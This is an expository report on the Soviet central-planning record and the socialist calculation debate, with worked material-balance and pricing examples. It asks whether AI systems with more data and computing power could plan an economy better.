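# What the record of central economic planning teaches about AI systems that optimize whole societies

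## How Soviet planning worked and why AI reopens the question

In central economic planning, a state body decides what each producer makes and who receives it. A market economy leaves both decisions to buying and selling. The Soviet Union practised central planning on the largest scale, from the first five-year plan of 1928 until shortly before its breakup in 1991. The state owned the factories, and Gosplan, the State Planning Committee in Moscow, drew up the national plans for their output. Lenin, the first head of the Soviet government, had wanted to turn the whole state economy into "one great machine", with a single plan guiding hundreds of millions of people, as Kurski, Efimov and colleagues recalled in *Reports Submitted to the United Nations Inter-Regional Seminar on Planning Techniques* (1964).

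Planning can be described as an optimization problem, in which planners look for the plan that best serves a stated goal within the limits of the country's resources. Soviet economists had the mathematics for this, linear programming, by the 1940s. Yet *Soviet Planning* (Kushnirsky, 1982), by an economist who had spent almost 14 years in one of Gosplan's research institutes, reports that Gosplan was still doing thousands of its calculations by hand around 1980. Under this system, the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but people were still queuing for shoes in 1983. Whether an AI system with far more data and computing power would do the same job better depends on why the planners did it badly, which requires looking at how they spent their year.

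### One year's plan

Orders passed from the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, to Gosplan and then to the ministries, each in charge of a branch of industry. The ministries directed the enterprises, which were single factories, mines or mills with their own managers. Five-year plans got more publicity but had little effect on daily production, which followed annual and quarterly plans. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, reconstructed the annual planning cycle of the 1930s from government files that had been secret until the 1990s.

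Planning began in June and July with a handful of very broad figures. The Politburo set little more than the growth of industry, the grain collection, freight traffic and the investment budget. Its instructions for the last quarter of 1936, the most detailed that Markevich and Gregory found, fixed industrial output at 19.7 billion rubles, 17.3 percent more than in the previous quarter, and railway loadings at 91,000 wagons a day. The Politburo left questions such as how to divide steel between tractors and bridges to Gosplan, which had about seven hundred specialists at the time.

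Between August and October, Gosplan turned the priorities into control figures, the preliminary targets for each ministry. According to Spechler's *Control Figures*, the ministries worked these out for some two to three hundred product groups and passed them down. Each enterprise replied with a bid listing what it expected to make and how much coal, metal, machinery and labour it would need. Managers routinely padded these bids. Their superiors knew this and cut the bids back using norms, fixed allowances of input per unit of output that were based largely on past experience. Some allocations had even less basis. The supply director at the heavy-industry ministry described giving one branch 100 units and another 90, then reversing the two in the next quarter to see what happened.

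Ministries spent the autumn haggling with Gosplan over resources. Kushnirsky, who knew the process as it stood in the 1970s, when the calendar started some months earlier, describes a "siege of the Gosplan" in which ministers arrived day after day with their retinues, diagrams and tables to ask for more. Gosplan kept a reserve for these requests, but it was never large enough. Kushnirsky counts the whole exchange as "one-and-a-half iterations": control figures went down, the draft plan came up, and altered targets went down again. Those targets could be quite unlike the numbers an enterprise had worked on, and it had no further round in which to object.

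The government approved the annual plan around New Year, but many factories still had no confirmed targets when the plan year started on 1 January. In the 1930s metal plants were often still waiting for theirs in February and March, and by mid-September 1938 the heavy-industry ministry's branch offices had approved only 71.5 percent of that year's enterprise plans. Factories worked from provisional agreements in the meantime.

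Plans kept changing after they were approved. Halfway through one quarter of 1937, the metals administration raised the Dzerzhinsky works' target for marketed output by 30 percent. In 1946 the aviation minister complained that one plan would be better than twenty changes to it. Stalin thought such revision was a strength, and called any plan a "first approximation" to be corrected by experience. The practice continued after his death. *An Economic History of Russia* (Merchants and Mechanics, 2017), a digest of two standard books on the system, gives six to ten major revisions a year for a typical enterprise.

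The Soviet record is less direct evidence about optimization than it seems, because the plans that failed were negotiated, late and constantly amended. Eugene Zaleski, an economist who spent years comparing the plans with their results, preferred to call the economy "centrally managed" rather than centrally planned. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) makes the related point that the optimally planned economy never came close to being tried.

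### A material balance for steel

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table that matches the planned supply of one good to its planned uses. According to Linz's *Material Balances*, production plus stocks plus imports must equal the demand from industry, households and exports. Here is a small example, with invented figures, for a year when the leadership has decided to expand the Siberian oil fields and the oil ministry has asked for more pipe.

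| Sources of steel | Million tonnes | Uses of steel | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine-building | 42 |
| Stocks | 4 | Construction | 32 |
| Imports | 2 | Railways | 15 |
| | | Oil industry | 13 |
| | | Household goods | 5 |
| | | Exports | 4 |
| **Total** | **106** | **Total** | **111** |

The uses of steel exceed the sources by 5 million tonnes, so the planners order the mills to make 5 million more. If the norms allow 0.8 tonnes of coking coal and 1.5 tonnes of iron ore per tonne of steel, the mills need another 4 million tonnes of coal and 7.5 million of ore, and both materials, which had been in balance, are now short. The mines can dig more, but they use steel for rails, props and machinery. At 0.05 tonnes of steel per tonne of coal and 0.02 per tonne of ore, they need another 0.35 million tonnes of steel. Making that steel takes more coal and ore, which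 in turn takes about 0.02 million tonnes more steel, and so on. Each addition is 7 percent of the one before, so the mills must make about 5.38 million extra tonnes in total. An order for only 5 million still leaves steel short, and the extra coal may also upset the balances for electricity, mining machines and freight.

The alternative is to give one of the users less steel. Taking 5 million tonnes from machine-building balances the steel table at once but unbalances the table for machines, some of which were going to the mines. Soviet planners generally tried to cut sectors whose output no important user was waiting for. Linz notes that they left the prices of scarce goods alone and rationed by priority, so the sectors serving consumers went short. *Material Balances Under Uncertainty* treats these non-priority sectors, along with reserves, as a cushion for errors in the plan.

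Chasing a correction round the economy has a simple mathematical form, which Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, use as a model of the process. Let *X* be the list of output targets, *D* the list of final deliveries wanted, and *A* the table of how much of each good goes into a unit of every other. Each round sets the new targets equal to what the old ones would use up plus the final deliveries:

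*X*ₜ = *A* *X*ₜ₋₁ + *D*

In any economy able to produce more than it uses up, the errors shrink from round to round and the targets settle at the consistent plan, (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*D*, where *I* is the identity matrix. A planner who knew *A* could calculate this plan in one step. Manove and Weitzman tried the procedure on Soviet data for 1966, grouped into 19 sectors, starting from randomly disturbed targets. On average, 22% of the initial imbalance remained after one round, 3.5% after two and less than 1% after three.

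The first round removes 78 percent of the imbalance and two more remove nearly all the rest, which gives some support to the view that the planners only lacked time. In practice they seldom went that far. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a data scientist's reading of the literature, reports that when planners raised a target they usually adjusted the direct suppliers but not the suppliers' suppliers, and factories then stood idle for lack of inputs. The model also favors planning by assuming that every sector can produce whatever the others order and reports its needs truthfully. And it aims only at consistency. A plan that balances can still be a poor one, because a material balance doesn't show whether the steel would have done more good somewhere else.

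### Twelve million products

A real economy has far more parts than nineteen sectors. Alec Nove, a British economist who studied the Soviet system, put the number of identifiably different products in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball-bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. He put the number of industrial establishments at close to 50,000, not including farms, building firms, transport and shops.

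The centre planned only a small fraction of this. By Kushnirsky's count, Gosplan drew up somewhat more than 2,000 material balances for the 1981 annual plan and about 400 for the five-year plan that began the same year. "Merchants and Mechanics" puts the annual figure at just under 30,000 goods, presumably because it includes balances drawn up below Gosplan. Even then, there was only one balance for about every 400 products. The balances covered millions of goods only as part of an aggregate and left out millions more.

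A balance for a broad category of goods can hide shortages within it. The balance for men's footwear, for example, can show supply matching demand while work boots run out and casual shoes pile up in the warehouse. The same problem arose whenever the plan was passed down to lower levels, because someone had to split the total for "rolled steel" into the grades and shapes that particular customers could use, and as Kushnirsky remarks, no mathematical method yields a unique way of dividing a total into its parts. Computers did let planners work in more detail. When Gosplan estimated the demand for rolled metal by hand, it could take 2,500 metal-using products into account, and with computers it covered more than 9,000.

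### Three failures and a test

Shalizi lists what a planner would need to compute the best plan for a country, including a quantity to maximize, complete knowledge of resources and techniques, and an immense amount of computing time. He also warns that people will lie to the planners about what they have and what they can do. The Soviet system met none of these requirements, and its shortcomings fall into three groups.

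The knowledge failure was that planners lacked the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants that a good plan requires. The incentive failure was that managers and officials, whose bonuses and careers depended on numerical plan targets, often gained more by misreporting or by meeting the letter of a target than by serving the plan's purpose. The objective failure was that nobody could state the economy's goals precisely enough to rank one plan above another.

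For each failure, one can ask what would happen if computing power were no longer scarce. More computation would remove only the failures that scarce computation caused. The steel example contains both kinds. Stopping after one and a half rounds is a computing problem, and a modern machine can run the rounds until nothing is left to correct. But a norm that misstates what a mine needs puts the same error into every round. "Merchants and Mechanics" gives the example of a railway, where the resources needed for a kilometre of track depend on whether the ground is firm or boggy. More computation does not help there, though better measurement might, so the test has to treat data and computing power separately.

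The distinction between incentive failures and computing failures is also less clear than it sounds, because they contributed to each other. Gosplan planned steel in tonnes partly because it could not handle thousands of grades, and a target in tonnes gave the mills a reason to roll their sheet too thick. Finer targets would have closed that loophole, so some apparent incentive failures may have resulted from limited computing capacity.

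Economists argued over most of this before the Soviet Union fell, usually assuming that computers would do the calculations and leave the judgments to people. Nove (1987), in *Markets and Socialism*, accepted that computers could speed up the calculations and help to reach a material balance, but insisted that "human beings, not computers, who administer priorities" would decide which new proposals deserved resources. AI reopens the question because a system that can read a proposal for a new plant, check its figures and compare it with the alternatives is doing part of the work that Nove reserved for officials. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*, which reprints an essay by Max Grunberg, ends with the question of whether today's technology would let the centre plan in full detail and, if so, whether consumers and workers would be better off.

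### What "an AI that optimizes a society" can mean

In the rest of this report, an AI planner is an AI system with authority to allocate resources, or to set prices, taxes or rules, for a whole society in pursuit of a stated goal. This definition includes some very different systems.

One kind of AI system would order physical output, telling a mill how many tonnes of a given grade of steel to send to each customer. This is Gosplan's job done by a computer. In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov champions such a scheme, an all-knowing machine that would run the physical economy without money. Another kind would set prices, taxes or rules and let people and firms make their own decisions within them. Glushkov's rivals in the novel want something close to this, in which a computer works out prices and enterprises buy and sell at those prices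 as they like. This second kind of system doesn't need to give each mill an order, but it still needs a goal, and people will still react to the prices in ways that suit them.

The remaining possibility is a single dominant AI that pursues one measure of welfare for everybody. It might work through orders, prices or both. It differs from the other kinds in its power, since no rival authority would exist to overrule it or try something else. A sound objection to an AI that issues production orders may not apply to one that adjusts taxes, so the later sections specify which kind they mean.

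Three views of why Soviet planning failed lead to different predictions about AI planning. The first is that planners lacked only data and computing power, so a machine with enough of both could succeed. The second, which descends from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the facts needed to allocate resources well are scattered among millions of people and emerge through market dealings, so no planner can ever hold them all. The third is that planning broke down because subordinates had reasons to mislead the centre and the centre had no exact goal to give them, and a faster computer solves neither problem.

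## The view that planners lacked only data and computing power

Supporters of the first view treat central planning as a calculation that people attempted before they had the computers for it. The argument began as a reply to Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist who claimed in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) explains his reasoning: a state that owns all the mines and machines has no market in them, so it has no prices to show how scarce they are and no way to tell which projects are worth their cost. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, gave Mises one answer that needed hardly any computing and, thirty years later, another that relied on a computer.

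### Lange's planning board

In Lange's 1936 scheme, people choose their jobs and buy consumer goods in ordinary markets. The state owns the factories, and a planning board announces a price for steel, machines and every other means of production. Managers take these prices as given. They must use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. At the end of each period, the board lowers the price of anything that has piled up and raises the price of anything that has run short.

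Suppose, with invented figures, that at a price of *p* rubles a tonne the steel mills offer *p* million tonnes and users order 200 − *p* million. The board starts at 80 rubles, so the mills make 80 million tonnes and users want 120 million. If the board adds a quarter of a ruble for every million tonnes of shortage, the price rises to 90, then 95, then 97.5. The shortage halves each time and the price approaches 100, even though the board never learns either formula. If the board adds a whole ruble per million tonnes, the price jumps to 120, falls back to 80 and keeps swinging between the two. Whether the price settles therefore depends on the size of the corrections, and in a real economy a change in the price of steel also shifts the demand for coal, aluminium and everything else.

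The idea came from Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century economist who imagined an auctioneer calling out prices until supply matched demand in every market. According to Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post hostile to planning, Lange and the economist Abba Lerner proposed that the state do the auctioneer's job. They also hoped the state could choose a fairer distribution of goods than the market would.

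The scheme was attractive because the board had to know so little. It needed only the stock figures, not a list of techniques or a survey of people's wants. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, who was a student in the 1930s, remembered a general feeling that Lange had won. Heilbroner had changed sides by 1990, when he told readers of *The New Yorker* that Mises had been right, as Boettke and colleagues recount.

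The Soviet record provides little evidence about Lange's board, because Gosplan rationed scarce goods instead of adjusting their prices. An AI planner built on Lange's model would set prices and give no production orders. Its weakness is that each round of price adjustment takes as long as making, shipping and selling the goods, and by then the technology and demand may have changed.

### The market as an old computer

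Lange's second answer, an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, dealt with the delay by running the rounds on a computer. Lange wrote that if he were redoing the 1936 piece, he would tell his critics to put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer and get the answer in less than a second. He now saw the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", a line that Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes from a critical history of the idea.

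Lange qualified this claim by conceding that some economic processes might involve too many goods and equations too difficult for any computer to handle, and that planners would have to keep using the market for those. He also thought computers were most useful for planning long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to conditions in twenty years.

In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott described a market economy as "a rather slow computer", because a price changes only after somebody has made too much or too little of something. Each step can take months or years, during which resources and wants change, so the calculation never finishes. A planning office where people exchange drafts may be even slower. A program can work through all the corrections before any steel is moved, and Cockshott estimated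 that the fastest computers of the time were about a hundred billion times as fast as hand calculation.

This is the strongest form of the case because it explains why Soviet planning did worse than markets without conceding that planning must always do worse. On this account, the planners ran the same sort of calculation on the slowest equipment available. The negotiations described earlier, which stopped after one and a half rounds, fit that explanation well. But the comparison assumes that the machine starts with correct figures for every technique and a settled list of what the country should produce. Cockshott acknowledges that the paper takes the desired output as given and does not examine how anyone decides on it.

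### Two networks, one refused and one overthrown

Victor Glushkov, a computer scientist who appears in Spufford's *Red Plenty*, proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* reports that the idea alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to create a special task force. The network, known by its Russian initials OGAS, would have linked a main centre in Moscow to around two hundred computing centres in large cities, and these to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Staff there would have entered figures for whoever needed them, without a ministry copying them out or making them look better along the way.

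Glushkov expected the network to cost at least 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans. In October 1970 the Politburo refused to pay for the full scheme. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, had opposed it. The historian Benjamin Peters, who wrote a book on the project, attributes the opposition largely to the finance ministry not wanting a rival, the Central Statistical Administration, to control the network. The leadership instead paid for separate computer systems in ministries and enterprises. Each ministry bought and programmed its own, and many could not exchange data.

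Chile built more of its system than the Soviet Union did, with far less equipment. Under the socialist president Salvador Allende, the English cybernetician Stafford Beer led Project Cybersyn from 1971. According to Novi magazin's *Cyber-socijalizam i lekcije za eru veštačke inteligencije*, a Serbian essay on the project, Cybersyn was meant to connect the nationalized firms with state institutions, speed up the flow of information and make it easier to respond to disruptions in production. Factories sent figures by telex to Santiago, where a program checked them for unusual movements. Warnings went first to the factory and reached higher officials only if the factory failed to fix the problem in time. The designers also built a control room, but it remained a prototype. As APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) notes, General Pinochet's coup of September 1973 ended the experiment.

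People who hold this view say that neither project was a fair test, and in a narrow sense they are right. OGAS never ran, so it did not test planning at all. Cybersyn lasted about two years, and its software flagged problems but did not work out the best plan. Its one notable success needed very little computing. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex lines to find out which roads were open and where it still had trucks, and kept some essential supplies moving. This shows that fast communication can help in an emergency, but it is poor evidence about running an economy in ordinary times.

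The refusal of OGAS is harder to set aside, because a ministry that padded its bids had good reason to dislike a network that would let Moscow read its factories' stock figures directly. If the data stayed poor because powerful people preferred it that way, the shortage of data was partly a result of bad incentives, and more hardware would not have fixed it. A defender of the view can answer that this was a failure to adopt the technology, which doesn't show how it would have worked once installed. That answer is sound as far as it goes, but an AI planner would also need people to install it and supply its figures.

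Critics of this view also cite the timing of the Soviet collapse, which is weaker evidence than it seems. The IMF (2025), in its magazine *F&D*, calls it a paradox that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off, despite considerable investment that included a Soviet answer to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. But spending on chip factories did not give Gosplan a computer network, and it still did much of its arithmetic by hand.

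### Cockshott and Cottrell's design

The fullest modern plan for such an economy is *Towards a New Socialism*, a 1993 book by Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell. Unlike Cockshott's own paper, it explains where the goal comes from.

Planners start with target quantities of final goods in physical units, such as pairs of shoes or kilowatt-hours. A computer then uses the same mathematics as the material balances to work out how much of every input the economy must produce, and checks the result against the available plant and labour. This stage does not use prices.

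Money disappears too. Workers receive credits for the hours they work, less a tax that pays for investment and public services. The credits do not circulate, since the shop cancels them when someone buys a coat, and nobody can accumulate them as capital. Each product has a labour value, meaning all the hours of work in it, including the hours in its inputs. If *l* is the list of hours worked directly on a unit of each good and *A* is the table of inputs from the last section, the labour values *v* satisfy

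*v* = *v* *A* + *l*

In the steel example, suppose a tonne of steel takes 5 hours of work at the mill, a tonne of coking coal 2 hours at the mine and a tonne of ore 1 hour. The coal and ore for a tonne of steel add 3.1 hours, and the steel used by the mines brings the total to about 8.7 hours.

Planners need prices as well as labour values. Shops set the price of each good, in credits, at the level that just clears the shelves, and planners compare that price with the good's labour value. If a coat containing 10 hours of labour sells out at 12 credits, buyers value it at more than the labour it took to make, and the planners order more. If an umbrella containing 5 hours of labour sells only at 4 credits, they order fewer. Planners use purchases to correct the plan week by week, much as planners in Lange's scheme use changes in stocks to correct prices.

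This feedback answers the complaint that planners cannot know what people want, at least for goods already in the shops. It reveals little about demand for products that nobody has made yet. Labour values also fail to reflect some kinds of scarcity. Oil from a nearly empty field may take few hours of labour to pump, so a planner who looked only at hours would undervalue it and use it up too quickly. The plan has to account for such limits separately.

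Cockshott and Cottrell believe that missing technology was the main obstacle to planning and that the rest is a matter of good institutional design. In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes, they write that planning also needs measures and incentives that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information". The most careful advocates of this view would therefore not accept that planners lacked "only" data and computing power.

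Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski add in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that firms such as Walmart and Amazon already plan internally on the scale of national economies, without using prices between their departments.

### The revival of 2026

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, brought the argument to a much larger audience. According to an extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he thinks AI could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy", a system that was never realistic in the twentieth century. He asks readers to imagine a super-AI with access to the data our devices record about every transaction. The Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) quotes and attacks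 his claim that such a machine "would surely bury Hayek".

Lange wanted a computer to find the right prices faster, whereas Sandbu suggests that AI might do without prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost", as Streetwise Professor quotes him. Streetwise Professor objects in the same blog post that once the AI makes the allocations, the transactions it learned from no longer take place. Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal avoids half of this problem, because consumers still shop and leave a record. But factories no longer bargain with one another, so the planner would have to learn about costs from measurements and reports. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), argue that powerful AI could make usable some of the local know-how that has never left the factory.

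China has debated the same possibility for longer. In 2018 Feng Xiang, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *The Washington Post* that with big data and strong feedback "a planned economy that actually works could at last be achievable" (quoted in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*, 2022). *The Economist* covered the subject in August 2026. According to Vesti.ru's Russian summary, *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), Chinese economists, including some with ties to state planning, think AI can fix an inherent defect of socialist economies: Gosplan could not analyse what people were buying, so goods kept running out. They want the state to own these tools because they expect private owners to use them to build monopolies.

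The summary's example of central planning's failure is canned seaweed. Soviet planners arranged for its mass production as a cheap food in the plan for 1981–1985, but hardly anyone wanted it, and shops stacked the tins into pyramids. A system that read every till would have detected the weak demand within weeks, but anyone who walked into a Soviet grocery could see it too, and the pyramids stayed. In this case, a lack of data mattered less than the lack of anyone with both the power to cancel the order and a reason to do so.

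Some of the Chinese optimism has little to do with computing. Pearls and Irritations' *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* describes academics loyal to the government who trust the state to direct investment well and who point to electric vehicles, high-speed rail and microchips. These are successes in choosing a few priorities, as Soviet planners also did with the first satellite, and they are much weaker evidence that a state can plan the supply of twelve million products.

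Sergio Martínez of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, observes that people have announced for a century that new technology would make central planning work, citing computers, then big data and now AI. These premature announcements are a good reason for doubt, but they don't settle the matter, because computers in 2026 can do things that those of Lange's time could not, such as analyze a factory's maintenance logs or generate questions for its engineers.

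### What the view predicts

If planners lacked only data and computing power, they should fail less as both increase. The Soviet evidence is mixed. Computers reached the planning offices as economic growth was slowing, and the economy did not recover. Supporters of this view can reply that the number of products grew faster than the computers improved. That may be true, but it makes the prediction hard to test on Soviet history.

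The view is easier to test on particular kinds of failure. If it is right, shortages that come from unfinished balancing should disappear first, and errors in the norms should fade as sensors and sales records replace guesses. On the strict form of the view, padded bids and targets met only on paper should disappear too, because a planner who can see everything can't be deceived. If an AI planner had all those records and managers still found ways to mislead it, or if nobody could tell it which of two feasible plans was better, then the Soviet planners lacked more than data and computing power.

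## The view that markets produce knowledge no planner can hold

Economists of the Austrian school think a faster computer would not have saved Gosplan, because nobody could have given it the figures it needed. Their view rests on two arguments that people often conflate, Mises's about missing prices and Hayek's about scattered facts. In *National Economic Planning*, the economist Don Lavoie (1985) presented "knowledge problem" as a new name for what Mises had called the calculation problem. The distinction matters because a computer that could make up for missing prices might still be unable to gather the scattered facts.

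### Mises's railway

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a new railway, and along which route. Suppose, with invented figures, that a route through a valley takes 60,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of work, while a shorter route with a tunnel takes 40,000 tonnes and 3 million hours. The tunnel saves 20,000 tonnes of steel but takes a million more hours, so it is the better choice only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 50 hours of work. An engineer can't settle that, because it depends on what everyone else could do with the steel and the workers.

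A private railway company would look up the price of steel and the going wage. Mises held that socialist planners have nothing to look up, for these reasons:

1. There are several ways to make almost anything, and they use different mixtures of inputs.
2. Nobody can tell which mixture costs least without expressing steel, labour and machines in a common unit.
3. Only money prices supply that unit, and they form only when the owners of the inputs trade them.
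4. Where the state owns all the inputs, nobody trades them.

The planners therefore cannot tell which method costs least. Mises thought trade between state bodies would not help. If a coal syndicate "sold" coal to an iron syndicate, no real price would form unless each owned its mines or mills, and that would no longer be socialism.

The argument is narrower than people often assume. Mises accepted that people under socialism could trade consumer goods for money, and that planners might know exactly which of these goods people wanted most. He also conceded that an unchanging economy could do without calculation, since it could keep repeating what had been established under the market.

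Labour values would not solve this problem. A planner who valued steel at the 8.7 hours of work per tonne in the earlier example would choose the valley. That would be a mistake if good ore were running out and other industries were willing to give 60 hours of work for a tonne of steel.

The third premise is the weak one. Mises granted that planners could value an input by working out which needs would go unmet if they withdrew it. This is close to what economists now call a shadow price, which is how much the best attainable result would improve if one more unit of a scarce resource were available. Mises replied that planners could not turn such values into a common money price. But a planner with an objective function, a formula that scores every possible plan, doesn't need money to compare inputs, because the shadow prices of steel and labour are both in units of the score. Dividing the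 shadow price of a tonne of steel by that of an hour of labour gives the number of hours a tonne is worth. State ownership alone therefore does not make comparison impossible, though the planner still has to obtain the goal and the data.

### Hayek's tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted more of the planners' case than Mises had. He wrote that with complete information about resources and preferences, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. He added that even a single mind in charge of a small economy would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much depended on it, in effect a shadow price. But he denied that anyone could ever have all the information.

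Hayek was thinking of everyday facts, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a tramp steamer about to sail half-empty. A committee of experts may well hold the best scientific knowledge, but these facts are useful for only a few days and only to somebody in a position to act on them. They also drop out of statistics, because statisticians have to count together things that differ in place and quality. Gosplan's material balances had this defect to an extreme degree, since each covered about 400 products.

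Hayek used tin to illustrate how a market adapts to change. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery does not need to know which happened. It uses less tin or switches to a substitute, which then becomes more expensive, so the substitute's other users economize too. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin and its substitutes more sparingly, although only a handful know the cause. Planners working with material balances would have had to learn of the shortage and then trace it through every table in which tin appeared.

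Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, his rhythm of speech and her memory of earlier meetings, and could not list the signs on a form. The institute concedes that driving once looked like a tacit skill and that cars now drive themselves, but it considers reading people's intentions a different kind of task.

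### Competition as discovery

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek argued that some facts are not available to collect until competition reveals them. On this view, a planner could not gather them all by sending out more sensors and interviewers. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner, and Hayek thought competition was likewise worthwhile only because it turns up facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. These include which things are goods at all and what abilities people have. A worker could not report all her useful skills to a government office, because she finds out which ones are useful when somebody offers to pay for them.

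In *The Economic Calculation Debate*, Israel Kirzner distinguishes the role of prices in discovery from two more familiar roles, making people economize on scarce things and passing on news such as a shortage of tin. Discovery depends on prices being wrong. If a coat sells for 50 dollars in one town and 80 in the next, the difference gives a trader a reason to find out why. Kirzner sees little of this idea in Mises's 1920 essay and thinks the Austrians worked it out while arguing with Lange and his allies, whereas Lavoie, in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), read it as present from the start. Either way, the idea exposes a gap in Lange's scheme, because his managers only respond to the board's prices and nobody has the job of noticing that the price list omits something people would want to buy.

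The Cosmos Institute's essay gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The essay concludes that no consumer survey, however large, could have led Sony to the Walkman, since people wanted one partly because it existed. The example is less decisive than it looks, because Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars, which a machine could have noticed too. But nobody could yet know whether they would pay for the new player, and the only sure way to find out was to make some and try to sell them.

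In the lecture, Hayek made two admissions that his followers seldom stress. The first was that nobody can test the theory where it matters, because a tester would need to know in advance the facts that competition is supposed to find. One can only compare whole societies, and he thought history clearly favoured those that used competition. The second was that an economy could produce more than a market does if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were in one place and could be put into a computer. Hayek thought this was unattainable, but the admission means that his objection to planning depends on the impossibility of getting that knowledge into the computer.

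### The argument applied to AI

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computation cannot replace competitive discovery. They dispute only that an AI-run socialism could achieve its aims, not that those aims are good. The central point for an AI planner, made by Boettke and Giguère in *Markets and Machines*, is that prices come out of exchange and are not raw facts for an algorithm to gather. The price of lithium, for example, rises because buyers are competing for it, and if nobody bid, there would be no price to record.

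The Cosmos Institute also objects that somebody has to decide what data to record. A file on the bank manager's meeting might contain the transcript and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake, so the AI would depend on the judgment of whoever designed the file. This is a good reason to distrust a fixed data set, but it is a weaker objection to a system that can request new measurements when its predictions fail.

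In his reply to Sandbu, Craig Pirrong, the finance professor who writes Streetwise Professor, made the more practical point that employees know a great deal that their employers don't, and that companies spend heavily on accounting systems and pay schemes to draw it out of them. If a firm struggles to learn what happens in its own workshops, he sees no reason why a national AI should find it easy. His argument combines two obstacles, since some employees cannot explain what they know and others do not want to.

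In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines supported this argument in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It attributes the failure of central planning to the nature of productive knowledge rather than to a lack of intelligence, and expects a centralized AI to meet the same difficulty. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the alternative, models that customers can train on their own know-how, but its account of the exceptions is still useful. It says AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and easy to state and no relevant fact is hidden. Routing freight trains comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, while running a restaurant meets neither.

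DBx (2026) responded to the statement on the blog Cafe Hayek, saying that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far, since AI, unlike an abacus, can watch a kitchen or question the chef. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) also reads Hayek as concerned with creating information as much as using it, but he asks whether markets will keep making good use of scattered knowledge in the age of generative AI.

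### A formal version

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) turns Mises's account of human action into formal axioms about choice, preference and scarcity, and uses the proof checker Lean to confirm that the axioms are consistent. It proves that every choice has an opportunity cost and, with five further assumptions, that each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent purpose. The paper gives the case against planning less support than its subject might suggest, because it does not yet prove anything about economic calculation. Its formal language has no terms for production, ownership, exchange, money or a planner.

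They do sketch two results for later work. One is that, without prices, the language cannot express the claim that an allocation is best for society, because it cannot distinguish two people in identical positions. Adding prices would solve this problem, but it seems that adding an objective function that ranks allocations directly would too.

The other result requires the language to include production, which would make it possible to describe an imaginary economy that mimics any given computer program. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so none could determine for every economy whether some feasible allocation reaches a chosen target. No single method would therefore work for all conceivable economies, but this would not show that any particular economy is beyond planning. A market could not solve the general problem either. Komendarczyk and colleagues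 also exempt an all-knowing planner, such as a deity, from their claims.

### Which steps apply to a machine

Lavoie wrote that modern production uses scattered knowledge in a way "of which comprehensive planning is logically incapable". The arguments support a weaker claim when examined step by step.

Any planner, human or machine, has to compare the value of steel and labour in a common unit and find out whether people will buy a product that does not exist yet. A more intelligent planner will guess better, but it still needs a trial to be sure. An AI planner could run that trial without private owners, by putting a thousand music players in the shops of one city and counting the sales. Deciding what to try is harder. Morita went ahead despite Sony's research, but in an economy with a single planner, a product that the planner expects to fail gets no materials. The planner could set some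 resources aside for other people to spend on ideas it thinks are poor, but the more it set aside, the more its economy would resemble a market.

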